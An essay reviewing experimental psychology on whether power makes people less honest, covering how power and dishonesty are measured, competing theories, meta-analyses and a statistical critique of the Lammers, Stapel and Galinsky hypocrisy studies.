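# Does gaining power make people less honest? The psychological evidence and its bearing on artificial agents

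## What power and dishonesty mean in these studies, and how both are measured

Social psychologists, management researchers and experimental economists study how power affects honesty. The suspicion that power corrupts is much older than the experiments. Plato wanted to keep out of office anyone whom power would tempt to serve himself, and the historian Lord Acton wrote that power "tends to corrupt". Psychologists have run experiments that give people control over others since David Kipnis did so in the 1970s, and research grew substantially after 2003, according to Guinote's *How Power Affects People* (2016). Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003) that power directs people towards rewards and action, while lack of power directs them towards threats and caution.

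If powerful people do cheat more than others, two different things could explain it. Power may change the person by weakening her commitment to honesty, so that she minds lying less. Or it may change only her circumstances. She may never have minded lying very much and stayed honest because she might be caught and punished, which power has made unlikely.

The accounts make different predictions, though both could be partly true. If power weakens commitment, powerful people should cheat more than others even when nobody can be caught. If power only removes penalties, that gap should close once everyone faces the same penalties, whether heavy or nonexistent. So a study can help decide between the accounts only if it is clear what power its participants had, what they did with it, and what penalties they risked.

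### Power and its relatives

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. The control is asymmetric because one party depends on the other more than the other depends on it. The resource must matter to somebody, so a manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want one. If those employees can get something as good elsewhere, the manager has less power than the job title suggests. Resources can be unpleasant, so the ability to punish also counts as power.

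Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power*, find this definition too narrow because a charismatic leader can move followers without controlling anything they need. They define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. Magee and Galinsky worry about defining power too broadly. If power means influence, the claim that power leads to influence is true by definition and can't be tested. The resource definition is handier for experiments on honesty, since an experimenter can give one person control over another's pay and then watch what happens.

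Several neighbouring ideas often travel with power, and each can occur alone.

| Term | Meaning | Someone who has it and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Asymmetric control over resources that other people value, including the ability to reward or punish them | A badly paid housing clerk, mild and little respected, who decides who gets a flat but thinks of himself as a cog |
| Sense of power | The feeling of being able to influence others | A quiet, hard-up committee member who wrongly believes that his colleagues follow his advice |
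| Status | Respect and esteem from other people | A shy retired teacher on a small pension whom the whole village admires |
| Dominance | A stable tendency to pursue influence by assertive or forceful means | A trainee who interrupts every meeting and knows that nobody heeds or likes her |
| Wealth | Ownership of money and other assets | An heir who lives alone, employs no one and is a stranger to his neighbours |

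Confusing power with status, dominance or wealth can distort a result. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which status went with fairer treatment of others and power with less fair treatment. A researcher who measured only "high rank" might find no effect because the two had cancelled out. If dominant people cheat more to begin with, a researcher who surveys managers may attribute to their position cheating that comes from their personality. People can also gain power without being dominant. Cheng et al. (2013) give the example of Warren Buffett, who reached the top of his industry with a reputation for steering his executives rather than controlling their every decision. Wealth gives its owner power only when someone else needs money from them, so studies of the rich are at best indirect evidence about the powerful.

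Researchers usually measure the sense of power by questionnaire. In the best-known one, the Personal Sense of Power Scale, people rate how far they agree with items such as "My wishes do not carry much weight" (*Overview and Characteristics of Scales Assessing Power, Status, Dominance, and Prestige*). But Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, argue that existing scales often mix the perceived ability to control others with the capacity to resist their influence. This is a problem for studies of dishonesty because a person whom others cannot influence is also likely to be hard to punish.

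### Lying, cheating and merely taking more

"Dishonesty" also covers a range of behaviours. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. Cheating means breaking the rules of a task to gain from it, which can be done without saying anything, as when a student copies from a neighbour's paper. A guest who praises a dinner he disliked is lying but not cheating. Rule-breaking is broader and includes acts that deceive no one, such as parking on the pavement in full view. Selfish allocation means taking the larger share when the rules leave the choice open. Moral hypocrisy means holding others to a standard that one does not apply to oneself, in judgment or in conduct. A person can become more hypocritical just by judging others more harshly, without behaving any differently.

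Most people will take the maximum payment when it is offered, but far fewer will lie to get it. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) let students in Zurich earn between 0 and 5 Swiss francs by reporting a die roll that no one else saw, and 35% of first-time participants claimed the full 5 francs. When 34 other participants could simply choose a payment from the same range, without a die, 85% took 5 francs. An experiment in which powerful people keep more money for themselves may therefore show nothing about whether they would lie for it.

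Writers on power do move from evidence of selfishness to claims about corruption. Sturm and Antonakis report that consumers who felt powerful spent more on themselves, and in the next sentence suggest that power may make people "more selfish, even corrupt". Spending more on oneself is not corruption, but they go on to cite much better evidence, an experiment with real money and a stated norm. In an often-cited experiment in *From Power to Action* (2003), Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee found that people primed to feel powerful were more likely to do something about an annoying fan in the room. It was unclear whether participants were allowed to touch the fan, so doing so might show a mild disregard for rules, but it did not involve lying.

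### Creating power in an experiment

Researchers who compare real managers with their subordinates cannot separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it. Researchers usually address this problem by assigning power at random, which they commonly do in one of four ways.

The easiest method to run is the power recall task. Participants in the high-power group write about an incident in which they had power over someone, meaning that they could evaluate that person or control whether the person got something. They describe what happened and how it felt. A low-power group writes about an incident in which someone had power over them, and some studies add a neutral group that writes about something ordinary, such as the previous day. Some researchers doubt that the task works. If it does, it changes how powerful participants feel without giving them control over anything.

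Sturm and Antonakis think the instructions can reveal the topic of the study. A participant who has just written an essay about being powerful may then behave as she imagines powerful people behave. This demand effect pushes the results in the direction the experimenter hopes for. Counting the references to power in the essays doesn't rule it out, since the count only shows that participants wrote what they were asked to write.

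Word puzzles are a subtler alternative. Participants unscramble sentences or search a grid for words, some of which relate to power, without knowing that the words matter. This makes demand effects less likely, but it is harder to say what participants have acquired, because thinking about power does not necessarily make them feel powerful and the puzzle gives them no actual power.

A third method is to assign roles. In the weakest versions, participants only imagine being a boss or an employee. In stronger ones, the role has consequences. Guinote describes experiments in which managers received a fixed wage while subordinates' pay depended on the managers' evaluations. In another experiment, by Fiske and Dépret, participants assessed internship applicants. The experimenters told one group that its judgments would carry 30% of the weight in the final decision and the other group that its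 judgments would carry none.

The fourth method gives people real control over other people's money. It typically uses a variant of the dictator game, in which one player, picked at random, divides a sum between himself and a passive partner. The experimenter can increase the player's power by adding partners or by offering harsher options, such as one that earns him money but costs the others more than he gains. Sturm and Antonakis favour this approach, and recommend using neutral language and telling both the stronger and the weaker players which behaviour is appropriate, so that both groups receive the same hints about what is expected.

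Guinote writes that the various methods generally have similar effects. Sturm and Antonakis had already argued that even if feeling powerful and being powerful gave matching results, that would not show that the effects of the feeling are real.

The methods are also not interchangeable because they differ in how well they can separate the two explanations of powerful people's dishonesty. A dictator's partner cannot retaliate, so the dictator gains control and impunity together. If he behaves worse as his control grows, he may have changed, or he may only have more to gain and less to fear. The recall task leaves actual penalties unchanged, so a rise in cheating after it would favour weakened commitment, but only under two substantial assumptions: that demand effects did not produce the rise, and that feeling powerful did not make detection seem less likely.

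### Why a neutral group matters

Many experiments compare people given high power with people given low power, without a neutral control group. Lammers et al. summarise a series of well-known findings from the recall task as differences between the powerful and "powerless individuals". Such a difference shows that power has some effect, but not whether high power, low power or both changed people's behaviour.

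An experiment that compares only a high-power group with a low-power group can't show whether power made people less honest, powerlessness made them more honest, or both. In an invented example, 40% of the high-power group cheat and 25% of the low-power group do. If 25% of a neutral group would have cheated, power made people less honest. If 40% would have, power had no effect and powerlessness made people more honest. If 32% would have, both happened. Only the first and third cases fit Acton's claim that power corrupts.

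The middle possibility is plausible. Keltner and colleagues associate reduced power with threat, punishment and social constraint, so their theory implies that low power should change behavior as well as high power. People who have just been reminded of a domineering boss may become more careful. The powerful would then look corrupt by comparison, even though their own behavior had not changed.

Adding a neutral group helps, but it reintroduces the demand effect, because people in the high-power group know that the study concerns power and people who have written about yesterday don't. In experiments with roles, it can also be hard to say what counts as neutral. Fiske and Dépret's comparison group had no say over the applicants, but nobody had a say over them either, so they were bystanders rather than subordinates. An experiment with all three groups and a well-hidden purpose is the most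 informative, though it costs more.

### The private-report task

Dishonesty is hard to measure because people behave better when they expect an observer to catch them. The private-report task avoids this problem by making it impossible to detect whether any individual lied. In the standard version, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's die roll, participants reported their first roll and received that number of francs for a 1 to 5 and nothing for a 6. The experimenters left the room and invited participants to roll several times, officially to check that the die was fair, but also so that the face left showing would not reveal the first roll.

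If all 389 first-time participants had told the truth, about one in six would have reported each payoff. Instead, 35% reported 5 francs and 6.4% reported zero. So many reports of the highest payoff and so few of the lowest show that some participants lied, but no single report can be identified as a lie.

With two outcomes, such as a coin flip, the calculation is short. Let p be the chance of winning and r the share of participants who claim to have won. Assume that every real winner says so. Winners then contribute p to the claims, and if a share L of the losers lie, they contribute L × (1 − p). So

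r = p + L(1 − p), and therefore L = (r − p)/(1 − p).

Suppose a fair coin decides the prize and 65% claim to have won. Then p = 0.5, r = 0.65, and L = 0.15/0.5 = 0.30. In a group of 100, about 50 should have lost, but only 35 admit it, so about 15 of the 50 losers lied. The answer is 30% rather than 15% because the winners had no reason to lie, so they should not count as people who resisted temptation.

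The formula is exact only if half the participants actually flipped heads. Hugh-Jones (2019), in *True lies*, points out that if one person in three reports heads, the same arithmetic yields a negative number of liars. Larger groups reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. For the example above, with 100 participants, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 49%. Hugh-Jones calculates that a sample of 100 has an 81% chance of detecting any lying at all when a quarter of losers lie, but only a 21% chance when a tenth do. Comparing a powerful group with a powerless one is harder still. With 100 people in each, the estimated lying rates would have to differ by about 26 or 27 percentage points to be statistically significant by the conventional test.

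Some people also lie without claiming the largest payoff. In the Zurich data, 27% reported 4 francs, well above the one in six expected if everyone were honest. If only 5 francs counts as winning, the formula estimates that 22% of those who rolled something worse lied to get a win. If 4 or 5 francs counts, the estimate is 43%. Both figures are valid, but studies that define winning differently are measuring different things.

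Despite these limits, the task suits the question about power unusually well. Nobody can be punished for a particular lie, so lighter penalties would be a poor explanation if a powerful group lied more. Powerful people might still lie more because they worry less about looking suspicious. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested how much such worry affects people's claims by having 137 participants return their unclaimed coins in sealed, untraceable envelopes. These participants' claims did not differ significantly from those of a comparison group whose envelopes the experimenters could trace.

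People also clearly have some commitment to honesty that power could weaken. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), pooled 429 treatments with more than 44,000 participants. On a scale where 0 is what honest reporting would produce and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum, the average was 0.234. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, despite facing no apparent penalty, whether the stakes were a few cents or 50 dollars.

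The task lets researchers compare the average claims of a powerful and a powerless group, but not identify which individuals lied. In the coin example, 65 people claim to have won and about 15 of them are lying, so any given claimant is probably telling the truth. Researchers also cannot tell whether someone who truthfully reported a win would have lied after losing. Many reports from the same person reduce the uncertainty, since an honest player has less than one chance in a thousand of winning ten coin flips in a row. In the repeated coin-flip experiments that Abeler and colleagues collected, fewer than 1 participant in 20 claimed to have won every time.

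## How power is thought to loosen restraint

Psychologists have several theories about how power changes people, and most experiments since 2003 have drawn on the approach-inhibition theory of Keltner and colleagues.

### From rewards to disinhibition

The theory relies on two motivational systems that the psychologist Jeffrey Gray described. The approach system responds to possible rewards and moves people towards them. The inhibition system interrupts what a person is doing, puts her on her guard and makes her feel worse. Keltner and colleagues argue that having power activates the approach system and that lacking power activates the inhibition system.

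Suppose a doctor becomes head of her hospital department. She now controls a budget and a rota, and people do what she asks. With more rewards within reach and fewer people able to get in her way, she starts to notice opportunities, including what her colleagues could do for her. Her mood improves. She also thinks more automatically, relying on what Keltner and colleagues called "snap judgments" in an early version of their paper. She then becomes more likely to do whatever she feels like doing, which psychologists call disinhibition. She might open a new clinic or talk at length in a short meeting.

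A junior doctor whose contract she can decline to renew experiences the opposite sequence. He has less to gain and more to fear, so he watches for threats, for what she wants, and for qualities of his own she might find useful. His mood is worse. He thinks carefully before he speaks and often stays silent. *Expressive Suppression Within Task-Oriented Dyads* reviews studies finding that people with low power talk less and more often press their lips together to hold back an expression.

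Even if power makes people less inhibited, it may not make them less honest. Keltner and colleagues predict that power makes socially inappropriate behaviour more likely, but that includes behaviour that isn't dishonest, such as interrupting people. Some lies also require a lot of inhibition. Someone who blurts out a flattering falsehood about himself may be disinhibited, but an accountant who keeps two sets of books for ten years has to be patient, careful and alert to threats, which sounds more like the junior doctor, who has less power, than his boss.

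The theory's answer to the question about penalties is also mixed. The department head is freer partly because fewer people can punish her, and Keltner and colleagues list accountability among the conditions that may alter the effects of power. Under their theory, she may also pay less attention to the penalties that remain. She could then lie more because she has stopped thinking about getting caught, even if she minds lying as much as before.

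Guinote reviews fairly direct evidence that power moves people towards action. In an experiment by Maner and colleagues, participants responded to sounds by pressing keys that stood for movements towards the body or away from it. Those primed with power found the approach movements easier. The evidence on mood was more mixed when Guinote wrote, and she doubts that powerful people mainly seek pleasure.

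One of her reasons comes from an experiment with monkeys. Morgan and colleagues housed the animals singly and then in groups, where some became dominant. The dominant monkeys developed higher levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, but when the researchers made cocaine available, the subordinates took more of it. If high rank made animals hungrier for rewards, the dominant monkeys should have taken more. Guinote also cites Joshi and Fast, who found that powerful people tended to choose a larger reward later over a smaller one now, which would be unexpected if they had lost their self-restraint.

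### Goals, distance and character

Guinote concludes that power makes people pursue their goals harder, and that most of these goals have little to do with pleasure. She proposes, in her situated focus theory, that powerful people concentrate on whatever goal is most prominent at the moment and neglect the rest. In one of her experiments, participants described either a working day or a social day and then read information about both work and social life. Powerful participants paid more attention than powerless ones to the information that matched the day they had described.

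Such concentration on a goal can make people worse at planning. Weick and Guinote asked students to make decisions about regulations, and told some of them that the decisions would affect other students. The students who were told this were more likely to underestimate how long their own coursework would take. They had focused on finishing it and thought too little about what might delay them.

If Guinote is right, power has no fixed effect on honesty. It may lead a sales manager intent on reaching her quarterly target to give little thought to whether her figures are true. The same amount of power should make an auditor who is intent on getting the figures right more scrupulous.

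Magee and Smith (2013), in *The social distance theory of power*, start from relationships in which one person depends more on the other. The powerful person can reach her goals without much help, so she has less reason to seek a connection. *Why Not All the Powerful Abuse?* explains that the powerless person needs what she has and wants contact more. As a result, she feels more distant from him than he does from her. Magee and Smith argue that this distance also leads powerful people to think more abstractly.

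Magee and Smith's theory could imply that power makes people either less honest or more honest. Someone who feels distant from the people she deceives may feel less sorry for them. But thinking abstractly might also help her remember her principles when she faces a small temptation, and Magee and Smith do apply their theory to self-control and to how closely people's behaviour matches their values.

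Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues (2012) noted in *Power Increases Social Distance* that there had been little direct evidence that power creates distance between people. They ran five experiments and found that it does. A study Emily Rutter presented at a psychology conference points the other way. According to Live Science's *Power Leads to Illusions of Closeness*, people who felt powerful felt more similar to a person who was judging them, and so feared the judgment less. In a private-report task, where people may limit their lying for fear of looking suspicious, less fear of judgment could increase lying even among people who feel close to others.

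Many findings fit more than one theory. *Power, Distress, and Compassion* reports an experiment in which pairs of participants told each other about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. The researchers had predicted this from approach-inhibition theory, but it also follows from the theory that power creates distance. They also measured participants' sense of power rather than assigning it, so the lower compassion may have come first.

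In a more informative set of studies, Overbeck and Park (2001) had some participants decide the outcomes of interactions and made others depend on those decisions. The powerful participants were better at telling their subordinates apart as individuals, which counts against the idea that power makes people remote. This advantage weakened when a task focused their responsibility on the organisation rather than on people, as Guinote's theory would predict. Overbeck and Park did not study lying, but a researcher could test whether goals or distance make powerful people dishonest by copying their method and changing the goal while keeping the amount of power the same.

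Another possibility is that power amplifies the traits people already have. Guinote describes work by Chen and colleagues in which people who keep a tally of favours acted more selfishly when they had power, whereas people who attend to others' needs became more generous. This is hard to reconcile with the power paradox, Keltner's later claim that considerate people lose their consideration once they have power. Guinote and colleagues also filmed groups of participants introducing themselves and working together. Observers who did not know which groups had power rated the members of the powerful groups as more varied in personality.

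Guinote treats lasting traits and passing goals as the same kind of influence, since a trait is more or less a set of concerns that are nearly always active. Still, if power amplifies traits, an honest person should remain honest when she moves from the audit office to the sales floor, whereas if it sharpens the current goal, the move could change how honest she is.

Amplification would also be easy to miss. In a hypothetical group, half the people are fairly scrupulous. Without power, 20% of the scrupulous half and 40% of the less scrupulous half would cheat. With power, 10% of the scrupulous half and 50% of the other half would. Overall, 30% cheat either way, so a researcher who compared only the averages would report that power had no effect, though it had changed the behaviour of one person in ten. Because the private-report task yields only averages, researchers who want to detect amplification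 have to measure people's scruples before giving them power.

These theories mostly concern how much power a person has, but the other person's power may also have effects. Two business partners who could each ruin the other both have a lot of power. *Actor and partner power are distinct and have differential effects* reports that people with little power themselves were more inhibited, and that people whose partner had a lot of power paid more attention to the partner's needs and goals. The same pattern appeared in relationships with bosses. So if an executive lies to her staff but not to her fellow executives, her own power may not explain the difference, since her position is the same in both cases.

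### What the pooled studies support

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest test of Keltner's theory in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*. They combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants, and concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more automatic thinking, better mood and less inhibited behaviour. It was also linked, more weakly, to less attention to threats, less controlled thinking, fewer bad feelings and less holding back.

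They also asked how power affects behaviour. Attention, thinking and feeling all played a part, but feeling accounted for most of the indirect effect. Powerful people reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without power reported more fear, nervousness and distress. In an interview with the W. P. Carey School of Business for *Why power makes people bolder*, Sabey explained that "we feel more than we think", which comes close to restating the result. The theory goes a little further, suggesting that fear of a boss can keep someone silent without any reasoning on her part, and that she can start to speak up just as automatically once the fear is gone.

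The result favours Keltner and colleagues, who gave mood a central role, over Guinote, who wanted to give it a smaller one. But it does not establish the causal order. People who act boldly and get what they want may feel better afterwards, and cheerful people may overrate their influence. In either case, a statistical model in which power affects behaviour through mood can fit the data well.

The bigger difficulty for the question of honesty is that disinhibited behaviour covers so much. Sabey's examples include aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment, but also helping others and speaking up. He compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever "would normally be there". In this sense, a director who falsifies the accounts and an employee who finally tells the board about it are both disinhibited. Even strong evidence for the theory therefore would not show whether powerful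 people are less honest, more honest or neither. To find out, researchers need to study dishonesty separately.

*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) divides approach behaviour into a positive kind, such as speaking up, innovating and sharing knowledge, and a negative kind that harms others or breaks social norms. The negative kind includes dishonesty, deception, corruption and moral hypocrisy, but also aggression, competition and corporate over-investment. After correction for measurement error, power correlated about as strongly with the negative behaviours (0.192) as with the positive ones (0.213).

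Neither correlation is large, and differences in power account for less than 4% of the variation in the negative behaviours. The correlation for negative behaviour also varies widely. Wei and Jiao estimate that its true value lies between −0.17 and 0.51 in 80% of settings. If these values are normally distributed, powerful people would do less of these things in about a quarter of settings. Guinote would expect this variation, as would anyone who thinks that power amplifies traits. A theory that power simply loosens restraint would need to explain why it often doesn't.

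The two meta-analyses also disagree about helping. Sabey counts it as bold behaviour that power encourages. Wei and Jiao classify helping, donating and other altruistic acts as inhibited behaviour, reasoning that people who hold back attend more to others. They found that these acts had a weak negative correlation with power (−0.074), which wasn't statistically significant. If researchers can count either more or less helping as support for the theory, helping is a weak test of it.

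Wei and Jiao focus on the difference between objective power, which comes with a position, and felt power, the sense of having power. The two are only moderately correlated (0.42). Felt power correlated more strongly with approach behaviour (0.233) than objective power did (0.093), and it accounted for 89% of the variation that the two together explained. Once Wei and Jiao controlled for felt power, a high position no longer predicted approach behaviour. It predicted slightly more inhibited behaviour, although that finding depends on only five samples.

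The comparison between felt and objective power is partly one between laboratories and workplaces, so it doesn't clearly show that a high position does little harm to someone who doesn't feel powerful. In *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, an earlier version of the paper, Wei and Jiao (2024) coded recall tasks, word puzzles and role-playing as felt power, and things like rank in an organisation or a chief executive's control over the firm as objective power. Surveys can also inflate the link between felt power and approach behaviour, because someone who likes to present herself as forceful may say both that she has influence and that she acts boldly. And these figures combine all approach behaviour, so they don't show whether felt power predicts lying better than a real position does.

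### Separating penalties from inner cost

A simple formula makes it easier to see what each theory implies. Let G be what a person would gain by a lie, d the chance of detection, and L the penalty if someone detects it. Let c be the inner cost of lying, which covers guilt and the damage to her opinion of herself, measured in the same units as the gain. She lies when

G > dL + c.

Power lowers d or L if it only removes penalties, and lowers c if it weakens commitment to honesty. Guinote draws a similar contrast between her own view, that power changes people, and an older one she associates with Max Weber, that powerful people can do as they like because they meet less resistance.

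Suppose G = 10, d = 0.2, L = 100 and c = 5. The expected penalty is 20, and adding c brings the total to 25. That is more than the gain of 10, so she stays honest. Then a promotion makes her hard to dismiss, and L falls to 30. The total is now 6 + 5 = 11, just above 10, so she still stays honest. If power also reduces c to 2, the total falls to 8 and she lies.

She lied only because both c and L had fallen, so neither fall can be singled out as the real cause. She was honest until her commitment, c, weakened, but if c had fallen to 2 while L stayed at 100, lying would have cost 22 and she would have told the truth.

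The promotion alone is enough to make a colleague with c = 0 lie, even though he himself hasn't changed, because it reduces what he stands to lose by lying from 20 to 6. Before their promotions, the two behaved identically, so nobody could have told from their records which of them cared about honesty.

A person with some inner aversion to lying may still lie if the penalty falls far enough. With an aversion of c = 5, she would lie as soon as the penalty L fell below 25. Someone whose aversion is at least as large as the gain from lying stays honest however light the penalty, though a larger gain might still tempt her.

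To isolate c, a researcher would offer powerful and powerless people the same gain and make detection impossible. With d = 0, the penalty drops out and a person lies when G > c. The private-report task comes close to this. But people act on the gains and risks they perceive, and the theories differ on how power changes those perceptions. The original theories do not take this form, so the following translation is loose.

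| What power does | Change in the formula | Lying by powerful people when gains are equal and d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Removes penalties | d or L falls | The same as anyone else's |
| Directs attention to rewards and away from threats | G counts for more and dL for less | More |
| Creates social distance | c falls, where it comes from concern for the person deceived | More, if there is a victim to feel sorry for |
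| Sharpens the current goal | Whatever serves the goal counts for more | More if the goal is money, less if it is accuracy |
| Amplifies traits | A low c falls and a high c rises | More by some people and less by others |

Even extra lying at d = 0 would not prove that inner cost had fallen, because power might instead make the gain count for more. If the gain counted double, she would lie when 2G > c, which is the same as G > c/2, exactly as if her inner cost had halved. This possibility matters in practice because Sabey and colleagues found that power increased people's attention to rewards more than it reduced their attention to threats.

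Evidence that supervision restrains powerful people is also less decisive than it first appears. Guinote describes a dictator game by Oc and colleagues in which power made participants keep more for themselves over several rounds. Candid feedback from the recipients made the divisions fairer, and compliant feedback made them more selfish. If the recipients could only complain, candid feedback may have worked by making the dictator ashamed rather than by holding the dictator accountable. Shame belongs in c, so an intervention that resembles a penalty may work on a person's conscience.

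Wei and Jiao found that felt power was more strongly linked to approach behaviour in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. Taken at face value, their estimate implies a correlation about 0.16 higher in China than in the United States. They suggest that powerful people in such countries are questioned and supervised less, which would mean a lower d. Since approach behaviour includes speaking up as well as deceiving people, the difference may have little to do with dishonesty.

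Guinote also suggests a way c itself could fall. People in power may believe they contribute more than others and therefore deserve more, and they don't always notice when they have broken a principle of fairness. Someone who thinks she is only taking what she is owed has little reason to feel guilty.

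## Power and moral hypocrisy

In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) proposed that power makes people stricter about others' behavior and laxer about their own. They reasoned that people in high positions feel entitled to set rules, as judges and teachers do, and to bend them a little. They reported five experiments with Dutch students, only the first of which gave participants a chance to cheat.

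### Condemning cheating and cheating

In the first experiment, 61 students sat in closed cubicles and did the power recall task, writing about an experience of either high or low power. Half then rated how acceptable it is for people to overclaim travel expenses. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice in private to determine how many tickets they would get in a lottery with prizes of €100, €50 and €25. They reported their own rolls, and nobody checked them. The dice gave a number from 0 to 99, so an honest group would average about 50 tickets.

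The high-power students judged overclaiming more harshly than the low-power students (p = .08), and they claimed more tickets (p = .04). Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if power had no effect. Only the difference in tickets is significant by the usual threshold of .05, and only just.

Lammers and colleagues put more weight on an interaction test, which had a p-value of .009. They converted the ratings and the ticket claims to a common scale and tested whether power affected them differently. Power had moved the two measures in opposite directions, so the interaction in effect adds the two differences together and looks more convincing than either alone. The interaction is a fair test of whether power widens the gap between what people preach and what they practice. But the study's evidence on whether power makes people cheat comes only from the ticket claims,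 where the p-value was .04.

No student did both the judging task and the dice task, and the judging task was about expenses rather than dice. The experiment therefore could not show that any individual student was a hypocrite. It showed only that one group of high-power students judged strictly and that another group claimed a lot of tickets. Lammers and colleagues acknowledged that they could not compare judgment and behaviour directly, so they changed their method for the later experiments.

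The larger problem is the number of students. About 30 rolled the dice, or about 15 in each power group. Honest rolls from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of

√((100² − 1)/12) ≈ 28.9 tickets,

so the standard error of the difference between two groups of 15 is

28.9 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 10.5 tickets.

A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, which here means about 21 tickets. Even if every high-power student rolled twice and reported the better result, while every low-power student was honest, the high-power students would claim about 66 tickets on average and the others about 50. In an experiment of this size, that gap of just under 17 tickets would not be significant more often than not.

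The figure of 21 assumes that the claims varied as much as honest rolls do. If many students had claimed numbers close to 99, the claims would have varied less and a smaller gap would have been enough. Even so, a study that can detect only large effects will tend to exaggerate any effect it detects. A researcher would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 tickets.

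The design was otherwise good for distinguishing a weaker commitment to honesty from lighter penalties for lying, since nobody in either group risked punishment for a false claim. But the experiment had no neutral group, so the two groups may have differed because the low-power students were unusually honest, not because the high-power students were unusually dishonest.

Popular accounts were more confident. The Kellogg School of Management (2009), where Galinsky worked, presented the research as explaining why powerful people "don't practice what they preach". In *Power breeds hypocrisy*, the science journalist Ed Yong (2010) wrote that Lammers had found "solid evidence" that power corrupts. The evidence about conduct came from a dice task with about 30 students.

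### One rule for oneself and another for Kim

In the next three experiments, 172 students judged the same act when they did it themselves and when someone else did it. Each experiment created power in a different way. In Experiment 2, 42 students played prime ministers or civil servants in a simulated bureaucracy, where the prime ministers could direct the civil servants. In Experiment 3, 88 students did the recall task. In Experiment 4, 42 students did a word-search puzzle that brought power to mind.

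The students then rated how acceptable a minor offence was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable). In Experiment 2, the offence was breaking the speed limit on a quiet road when late for an appointment. In Experiment 3, it was leaving spare-time wages off a tax return. In Experiment 4, a person who needed a bicycle but couldn't afford one found a stolen bicycle that the thief had abandoned, and kept it rather than taking it to the police. In each experiment, half the students imagined committing the offence themselves, and the other half judged someone else who did.

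| Offence | Power | Own offence | Someone else's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | High | 7.63 | 6.33 | +1.30 |
| Speeding | Low | 7.23 | 7.33 | −0.10 |
| Undeclared wages | High | 7.57 | 6.63 | +0.94 |
| Undeclared wages | Low | 6.84 | 7.70 | −0.86 |
| Stolen bicycle | High | 4.43 | 2.93 | +1.50 |
| Stolen bicycle | Low | 3.16 | 4.70 | −1.54 |

High-power students excused themselves more readily than they excused others in all three experiments, with p-values of .02, .03 and .06. Low-power students judged themselves more harshly than they judged others in the wages and bicycle experiments. Lammers and colleagues had not expected this and named it "hypercrisy". The interaction between students' power and whether they judged themselves or others had p-values of .068 for speeding, .004 for wages and .007 for the bicycle.

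These are judgments of hypothetical acts, and someone who calls speeding acceptable has not lied. The table also shows that most of the contrast between high and low power came from how students judged other people, and judging others more harshly makes a person more hypocritical but not less honest. High-power students were harsher than low-power students on other people's offences by 1.00, 1.07 and 1.77 points, and more lenient about their own by only 0.40, 0.73 and 1.27.

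The lack of a neutral group matters even more here than it did with the dice. In the wages and bicycle cases, the low-power students' judgments were about as far from even-handed as the high-power students' were. If people ordinarily judge themselves and others alike, power and powerlessness had roughly equal and opposite effects. But Lammers and colleagues suggested that people tend towards hypocrisy by default, out of self-interest. In that case, the high-power students may have been close to normal, and powerlessness would explain much of the difference between the groups.

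The evidence that people by default judge their own misdeeds more leniently than other people's has since weakened. Lammers and colleagues based their method on a 2007 study by Valdesolo and DeSteno that reported this leniency. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated that study in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, using a plan they had fixed in advance. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication of the original study and classes it as a failure. Their study did not directly test the effect of power. If anything, its result makes it harder to dismiss the high-power students' leniency towards themselves as something everybody shows, but it also gives less reason to trust small experiments of this kind.

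Some of the printed statistics also don't fit the stated sample sizes. In these experiments, the degrees of freedom for the interaction should equal the number of participants minus four, one for each group, which gives 84 for the wages experiment and 38 for the bicycle experiment. The printed values are 68 and 70, respectively, in both the published paper and the accepted manuscript.

The effect sizes suggest what may have happened. The paper reports partial eta squared, the share of variation that an effect explains after other effects are set aside. It equals F/(F + df), where F is the test statistic and df the degrees of freedom. For the bicycle, F was 8.16 and the printed effect size was .18. The formula gives .18 with 38 degrees of freedom and .10 with 70, so the 70 is probably a misprint. For the wages, F was 9.05 and the printed effect size was .12, which fits 68 degrees of freedom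 rather than 84. That would mean the main test covered only 72 of the 88 students, yet the follow-up comparisons in the same experiment have the expected 84 degrees of freedom. Lammers and colleagues do not mention excluding anyone. The discrepancy could be a slip, and it doesn't change the direction of the means, but it leaves the strongest of the three interactions uncertain.

### Power that people think they don't deserve

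If entitlement causes the hypocrisy, people who think their power is undeserved should not show it. Experiment 5 tested this with 105 students, who each recalled a position of high or low power. Half of each group recalled a position they believed they were entitled to, and the other half recalled one they believed they were not. They then judged the stolen bicycle case, again either for themselves or for someone else.

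| Position recalled | Own offence | Someone else's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power, deserved | 6.90 | 5.09 | +1.81 |
| Low power, deserved | 4.38 | 4.69 | −0.31 |
| High power, undeserved | 3.87 | 6.00 | −2.13 |
| Low power, undeserved | 4.29 | 5.07 | −0.79 |

Students who recalled having power they deserved were more lenient toward themselves than toward others (p = .06), while those who recalled having power they didn't deserve were much harsher on themselves (p = .01). The effect of power on the two kinds of judgment depended on whether the power was deserved (p = .01). On this evidence, a manager who believes she earned her promotion is more likely to make exceptions for herself than one who believes she got the job because her uncle owns the firm.

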